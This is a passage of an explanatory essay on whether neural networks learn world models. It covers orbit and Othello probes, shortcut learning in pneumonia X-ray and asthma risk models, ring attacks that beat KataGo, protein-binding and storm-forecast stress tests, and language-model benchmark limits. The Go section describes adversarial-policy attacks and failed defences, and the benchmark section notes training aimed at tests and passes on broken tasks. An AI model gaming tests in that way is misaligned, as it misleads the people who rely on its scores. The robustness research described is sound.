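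The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) learned to predict the next positions. On new systems its R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A high R² is fairly easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Based on the study's error figures, repeating each planet's last position as the forecast would give an R² above 0.998. The transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error of that simple forecast, which is better evidence of its skill.

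The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. They first used our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly, and many had the wrong size or direction.

In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems. It is almost impossible to work out a planet's mass from its orbit, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each system used in the test. The masses within a system stay fixed, so anyone who knows Newton's law can work out all the other forces from one value and the distances.

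They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where ∝ means "is proportional to", which does not include distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For comparison, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and had it estimate each force from the two most similar examples. From these estimates, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so it could have found the law in the network's predictions if they had followed it.

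These formulas show that the network's forces did not follow Newton's law or any other single law that the search could find. A further test with two bodies of similar mass also failed to produce Newton's law. The formulas do not show that the network contains laws of its own, because a search returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and that formula can vary with the sample.

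### Why the orbit network failed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the network rather than prediction itself. The first problem was that Vafa and colleagues divided each position coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. A network starts with an arbitrary list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data which intervals are close together.

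The network learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the true coordinates from the trained network's token representations and got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps of points. A network needs accurate positions to compute the distances that determine gravity. A more complex probe might have found a better map, as happened with Othello, but the linear probe shows that the map was not available in a simple form.

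Using fewer intervals helps. In experiments with a simple wave, the error in the map followed the approximate formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But coarse intervals also make predictions less precise.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. To forecast many steps, a network uses its own predictions as input, so small mistakes lead to larger ones, and the predicted planet may end up in the sun or fly off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small mistakes. With a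 suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every training set size they tried.

The network still did not favour Newton. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When it could see only two positions, the result reversed, and the R² for the forces rose to about 0.999. Basic mechanics explains why two positions have this effect. For short time steps of length Δt,

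next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path towards the sun. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to compute the acceleration.

The network that saw 100 positions made better long-range forecasts than the one that saw two. It had also correctly learned that a single planet's orbit is an ellipse. An ellipse would give wrong forecasts if a rocket fired its engine or a second large body came near, but the training data included neither case. Training for accuracy on these orbits therefore favoured Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse. The researchers got a network to learn Newton's approach by showing it only two positions, which made an ellipse hard to fit.

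Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal assumptions that don't build in the physics. That description is fair for the noise and the ordinary numbers, but less so for the limit of two positions, which they chose because Newton's law has that form. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know what limit to set. Their task was also easier because every orbit had the same central mass, so the network only had to learn how gravity depends on distance, not on mass. They also used probes to look for forces inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network would apply Newton's law when learning something new.

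### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe for this purpose. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it generalises from little data. If a network has learned that certain situations are the same, it should also treat them alike in a new task. Despite its name, the probe does not read the network's internal activity. For the walker on a line, it works as follows.

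1. Toss a coin for each of the five positions to give it the label 0 or 1. Every list of moves that ends at a position gets that position's label.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples.
3. Have this copy predict the labels for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat the process with new coin tosses and fresh copies, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists. Two lists that end at the same position should get the same label every time, while lists that end at different positions should often get different ones.

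For example, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both take the walker from position 1 to position 2. Suppose the examples include the first sequence with the label 1. A network that generalises by position will also label the second sequence 1, but one that generalises by the last move may not.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same label to lists that end in the same state, meaning a position on the line or an arrangement of the Othello board. The other measures how well it distinguishes different states. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state. The table compares networks that had learned to predict moves with networks that started the new tasks from random weights. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network, and Mamba-2 is a newer design that, like the LSTM, keeps a running summary.

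| World | Network | Same state: trained | Same state: untrained | Different states: trained | Different states: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Five positions | LSTM | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Five positions | Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Othello | Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Othello | LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
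| Othello | Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

On the line, learning to predict moves clearly helped the LSTM and Mamba-2, but the transformer improved on one score and got slightly worse on the other. On Othello, nearly all the trained transformer's predicted moves were legal, but it was no more consistent than the untrained one and was worse at telling boards apart.

As in the experiment on a line, Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group Othello boards by which moves are legal next. The transformer's score for separating boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when different boards had the same legal moves. The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board. These networks often produced boards with some discs wrong but the correct legal moves.

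The Othello scores probably underrate the networks. The researchers labelled each complete board by coin toss, so boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to treat such boards alike, which is sensible for most purposes but lowers its score for separating them. Learning to predict moves helped a great deal in more natural tasks. When the researchers trained the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started from random weights. The random labels don't explain the low consistency scores, however, because identical boards should get the same label in any of these tasks.

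### A board that can be read but goes unused

A probe can read the Othello board almost perfectly from one network while another network, trained on the same kind of games, fails to rely on the board in a new task. One reason is that developers train the probe on many examples of the correct board, so it can find the relevant information even if that information is a minor part of the network's activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple case in which a network's activity has two parts. The first contains a perfect model of the world, but the later layers read only the second. A probe would find the model even though it had no effect on the output.

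The editing experiments rule out this possibility for move prediction in Othello, because changing the board changed the predicted moves. But a new task needs a new connection between the network's activity and its output, and further training strengthens whatever features fit the labelled examples most easily. With only 100 examples, many features may fit, and the ones that predict legal moves are already prominent near the output. Performance on the new task may therefore come to depend on those features, even though the middle layers still represent the board.

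This account is plausible and fits the finding that networks group boards by their legal moves, but nobody has confirmed it by tracing where the labels in the inductive bias probe come from. The account implies that a network can have a world model and still not use it for the next task. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria for a world model cover only whether the network has one. Under these criteria, a simple probe must not be able to read the model directly from the input, and the model must be more than a restatement of the output and must affect what the network does. The Othello board seems to meet all three.

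### From toy worlds to large models

The failure of a network trained only on orbits is weak evidence about large language models, which have also read physics textbooks that state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. It was not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were again not Newton's. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

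Success in a toy world doesn't transfer easily to general systems either. The network that learned Othello best was trained on 20 million random games, all played under the same fixed rules, and language has no equivalent of a complete and unbiased sample of legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that researchers can hope to find at most local world models in general systems, which work only in some contexts. For instance, a language model might keep track of the objects in a simple story but not those in a legal contract, so evidence that it can follow the story would not justify relying on it for the contract.

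Size is another difference. The largest toy networks have about 7 billion parameters, in Yuan and Søgaard's study, and most are much smaller. A larger network might have room for a more accurate model of its world, or for more shortcuts, and the toy results don't show which effect is stronger.

The strictest tests also need a complete list of the possible situations and a rule for deciding when two of them are the same. Researchers have both for Othello and for the streets of Manhattan, but nobody has them for cancer. Researchers therefore can't check whether a tumour detector treats two scans alike when, and only when, the disease is the same. Instead, they have to change the scanner, the hospital or the patients and see whether the predictions stay accurate.

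## Specialised predictors tested on unusual cases

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays showed a flaw when they were tested on images from a different hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, then tested them on new images from all three sources.

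They measured accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training source alone, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. The mixture was easier because knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. When an X-ray with pneumonia and one without were drawn at random from the mixture, the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH nearly three-quarters of the time, so a program could rank those pairs correctly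 without examining the lungs. A program that scored each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient made this easier, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

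To test whether the pneumonia detectors used this clue, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
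| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from familiar hospitals, but their scores in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between familiar hospitals and Indiana is large when pneumonia rates at the familiar hospitals are very unequal.

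Testing at another hospital won't expose a shortcut that works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on stored X-rays from almost anywhere but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Researchers made a cruder version of this mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published detectors used non-COVID images from a collection that included only children aged one to five. If the COVID patients were adults, a detector could score well by telling children from adults.

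### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one method produced rules that people could read, including one that assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma.

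The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. But a hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would take away the care that had kept their death rate low. As with the barometer, the records showed what happened under existing practice, not what would happen if that practice changed.

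Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern about them. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

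A more accurate test on the same kind of records would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so correcting the pattern would probably have lowered the model's score.

Caruana and colleagues later found a way to get both accuracy and readability. Their model computes a patient's risk as

risk score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

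Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can look at. The last sum covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination. On records of 14,199 patients, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve, but only after noticing that it is wrong, and could easily miss a misleading curve that looks medically sensible.

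### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, unlike in medicine, the rules determine exactly what counts as success. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It then searches possible continuations before it moves.

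KataGo is stronger at Go than any human. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone head start. Shin lost one of the first two games but won the third, and with it the match. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, gives his estimated chance of winning as 99% at the start of the final game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program only to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had no access to its weights. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined 10 million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won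 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

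Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's activity hardly differed until the 26th layer, where a few groups of units responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same units, which suggests they are involved in the error. A likely reason is that KataGo almost never forms such rings when it plays itself, so it has had little chance to learn how they work.

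KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, says this weakness was discovered around 2020 or 2021, before Wang and colleagues' attack, and recalls finding it in several programs. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously used it to win.

### How well the defences held

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one new version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move.

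*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a more thorough defence, in which attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The table also includes results from the project's web pages, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*. Every attack in the table uses some form of ring.

| Defender | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
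|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defence, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the last row shows most clearly. But the defenders kept losing to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people handle just as easily. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

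Another possible cause was the network design. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small patches, while a ring can stretch across much of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. But *Vision transformer*, another of the project's pages, reports that the original ring attack still worked against this program.

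A mixture of the two designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, and the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. This result is encouraging, but the games came from an attacker trained against a different program, and earlier defences also did well against old attacks and then failed against new ones. KataGo began switching to transformers in August 2026. The new networks are stronger at ordinary play, but ordinary play was not where KataGo was vulnerable.

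### Drug molecules in altered pockets

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein, where nearby amino acids, the protein's building blocks, hold them in place. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict where a molecule will bind. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four of these programs by changing the pocket of an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells.

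In one test, the researchers replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and left the ATP little room. The programs still tended to put the ATP in its original place, sometimes so close to the protein that atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

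The programs seem to have relied more on the enzyme's resemblance to proteins in their training data than on the forces in the pocket. Most of the protein stayed the same, and the programs had learned mainly from structures in which a molecule had bound, so they had few examples of a molecule failing to bind. These changes were extreme, though, and a drug developer is more likely to ask about a single mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug. The test gives a reason to check such predictions in the laboratory, but it does not measure how often they are wrong.

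### Storms beyond the training data

Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. AI models instead learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so they may fail on a storm stronger than any in those records.

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all tropical cyclones (the general term for hurricanes and typhoons) of Categories 3 to 5 from the data, then tested the model on storms of Category 5, the strongest class. It was about as accurate on everyday weather as a model trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there with some skill.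 This showed that it could generalise from strong storms in other regions, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse when typhoons made rare sudden turns, as Khanun did in 2023.

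Newer models, which predict a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one, have done much better on storm paths. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score, Google DeepMind's model FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went.

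FGN's peak winds were still too weak, while the physics-based system's were within 10% of the reference data on average. The training data may be part of the cause, since the main historical record FGN learned from also understates cyclone winds. Further training on another dataset did not remove the error. But once the researchers allowed for the weak winds, wind and air pressure varied together in the AI models' storms much as they do in the reference data. FGN had learned this relationship even though its training scored each quantity separately.

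The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025, which tested it outside the laboratory. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, calling the model "the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". In the same report, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says that by the end of the 2025 season it was already one of the best at predicting the path and strength of storms. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP news agency report, cites a paper in *Nature* that found the model's three-day forecasts as good on average as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

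Meszaros reports that conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted a path towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore there in October as a Category 2 storm.

These successes are compatible with the 2025 experiment. A hurricane's path depends largely on winds across a wide area, and the training data contains many examples of such winds for every day of the year. Isaias was also no stronger than storms in the historical record, so the forecasts for it did not test how the model handles a storm of unprecedented strength. They do weaken the older finding about unusual paths. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that AI models seem good at quickly predicting shifts in complicated steering winds.

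Brown also warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that they do not analyse live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. The centre's specialists therefore blend several models. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts they consult.

Researchers can also create storms that nobody has seen. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into something like Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012 after a rare westward turn. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. Emergency planners could use such storms to prepare. The storms have a drawback as a test of forecasting, because any mistake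 in the model that creates a storm becomes part of the storm.

### Failing to understand, or understanding something narrower

Some of these systems were good at predicting something other than what their users cared about. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and with that care, patients with asthma do have a lower risk. Similarly, the X-ray network was good at predicting which images in a particular collection were labelled "pneumonia".

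In the terms of Chen and colleagues' question, these systems may understand a narrower target T than their users suppose. But any system can be said to understand T if T is defined narrowly enough. LOOK-UP, for example, understands falling objects perfectly if T is the list of distances in its table. The description is informative only if we can also use it to predict where the system will fail.

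Someone who knows that the pneumonia model predicts deaths under normal care can expect it to underestimate the danger to any group that normally gets extra care, and can look for such groups. By the same reasoning, Zech and colleagues correctly expected that a larger difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals would improve their X-ray model's scores at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

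KataGo's failures are harder to excuse in this way. On an ability-based account, it is more accurate to say that KataGo does not understand rings, although it plays most of the game better than any human. The rules of capture are the same for a ring as for any other group, and novices can learn to defend one from a short explanation, but KataGo kept failing on new variants after training on many examples. One could say instead that it understands which positions win against opponents who play as it does. That description fits the way it learned, but would not have led anyone to look for rings or for the trick with the two stones.

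### How often unusual cases arise

A stress test measures how often a system fails on cases the tester chose. The harm from these failures also depends on how often such cases arise in use. Suppose a detector is wrong about 90% of patients with a particular condition. If one patient in 10,000 has the condition, these mistakes affect 0.009% of all patients, but if one in ten has it, they affect 9%.

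The tests described here rarely give that second number. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited KataGo's weakness in the years that professional players had studied with it, so it hardly mattered in ordinary games. The X-ray detector's problem was far more common, because every patient in Indiana came from a hospital it had not been trained on.

Past frequency can also be a poor guide to how often unusual cases will occur. Once people know about the ring attack, an opponent can try it in every game. Chalumeau and colleagues note that scientists expect a growing proportion of cyclones to be intense as the climate warms. If so, a weakness in forecasting intense cyclones would matter more each decade.

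Passing a stress test is also limited evidence of reliability. If a system passes n independent trials in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. KataGo's 50 straight wins against the original attacker were compatible with losing up to 6% of games to that attacker. They were not evidence of how KataGo would do against the retrained attacker, which won 47% of games. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, all typical of the cases the system will face.

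A system that fails a test may still be worth using, because the alternative may fail more often. Forecasters who rejected AI models in 2026 for underestimating peak winds would have based their first forecasts for Isaias on other models, which predicted that the storm would head towards the wrong state.

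## Language models tested on altered and unsolved problems

KataGo lost to ring attacks because rings were rare in its training games. It is much harder to tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text covers so much. Researchers therefore test language models on familiar problems altered so that a remembered answer would be wrong, or on unsolved problems, which have no answer to remember.

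### Scores that are too high or too low

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the test was in the training text. Suppose a model can solve 60% of an exam's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the exam. It will score about 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Surface cues can also inflate scores. If the longest option is correct on half the questions in a four-option test, a program that always picks it will score 50%, twice the 25% expected from guessing. Developers also sometimes train a model for a particular test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to coaching a pupil for a college entrance exam.

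Faulty tasks in a test may raise some scores and lower others. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, so if the estimate is right, it passed some of the broken tasks.

A model's test score also depends on the software that runs it. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures how well a model learns to play unfamiliar games. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the test's standard software. That software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record instead, the same model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. EconoTimes reported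 in October 2026 that the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter.

In these cases, a low score was a poor guide to what the model could do with better software. It was still a fair measure of the model and the standard software together, so anyone who plans to run a model in software that discards its notes should expect a score closer to the lower one.

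### School mathematics with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, took 100 word problems from a popular test of school mathematics and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. It then filled in each problem's blanks in 50 ways, producing 5,000 questions that required the same steps as the originals. A model that had memorised the original answers would do worse on the new versions.

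Many of the smaller models scored lower on the altered questions, but GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored about 95% on both the original and altered versions. With only 100 original questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about two percentage points, so a drop of a point or two could be due to chance. So even in 2024, this test gave little reason to think the strongest models were reciting answers.

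Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks cut some models' accuracy by as much as 65%, and even o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, lost 17.5 percentage points.

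School exercises rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model can learn to use every number. People also usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might suppose that Oliver threw the small ones away. The answer is still wrong under either explanation. Leading models have since moved on to research mathematics, so changed names are unlikely to cause errors, but a model that can solve hard problems may still be misled by a remark in an easy one.

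### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams for people depend on regularities like this, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions reveal the mistake. If language models go wrong in ways that people don't, they can pass those questions without understanding the concept. The paper's term for this is "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

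Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also classify examples, generate an example that met given conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. In a separate test, the researchers had each model produce examples and non-examples of the concepts, then asked it which were which.

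The paper scales some of its results so that 1 means no better than chance. Converted to plain error rates, they are as follows.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself about its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
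| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at generating and editing examples, but its judgments of its own examples were often inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent, yet it got more than half of the edits wrong. A model can therefore be consistently mistaken, and asking it to check its own work would not reveal the error.

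The study's weak point is its comparison with people, because the researchers did not give the same tasks to a human group. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality (a situation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses) and still misapply it. The researchers also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Performance on further questions improved only modestly, which suggests that the problem was not simply that a single definition was too easy a test.

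Some errors may also come from a narrower weakness than a missing concept. A model that processes tokens does not directly receive the sounds or syllables of a word, so it may know what a rhyme is but misjudge whether two words rhyme. For someone who wants a sonnet, the result is equally bad. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra or other current models, although the argument about exams applies to newer models too.

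### Puzzles that grow longer

Another paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), varied the size of puzzles instead of their wording. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

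The researchers compared models trained to write out long reasoning with similar models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. Models given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi still failed on the largest versions. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail at a higher level of difficulty but have the same fundamental limits.

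*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests counted limits on answer length as failures of reasoning. The models had to list every move, and a puzzle with 15 discs requires 32,767 moves, which can exceed the longest answer a model can give. Models could write a short program to solve the puzzle when asked for that instead. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them.

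The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The limit on output length explains less, because models were already failing at around ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves would have fitted. Accumulated small errors are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n moves right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.999, that is 99% for three discs, 36% for ten and practically zero for 15. A model could have learned the method and still rarely complete a long solution, just as a person might make a mistake when writing out a thousand moves without a board.

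Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it typically went wrong within the first five moves of a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11. Accumulating errors don't explain such early failures. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, while larger river-crossing puzzles are rare online, so the model seems to depend on familiar examples.

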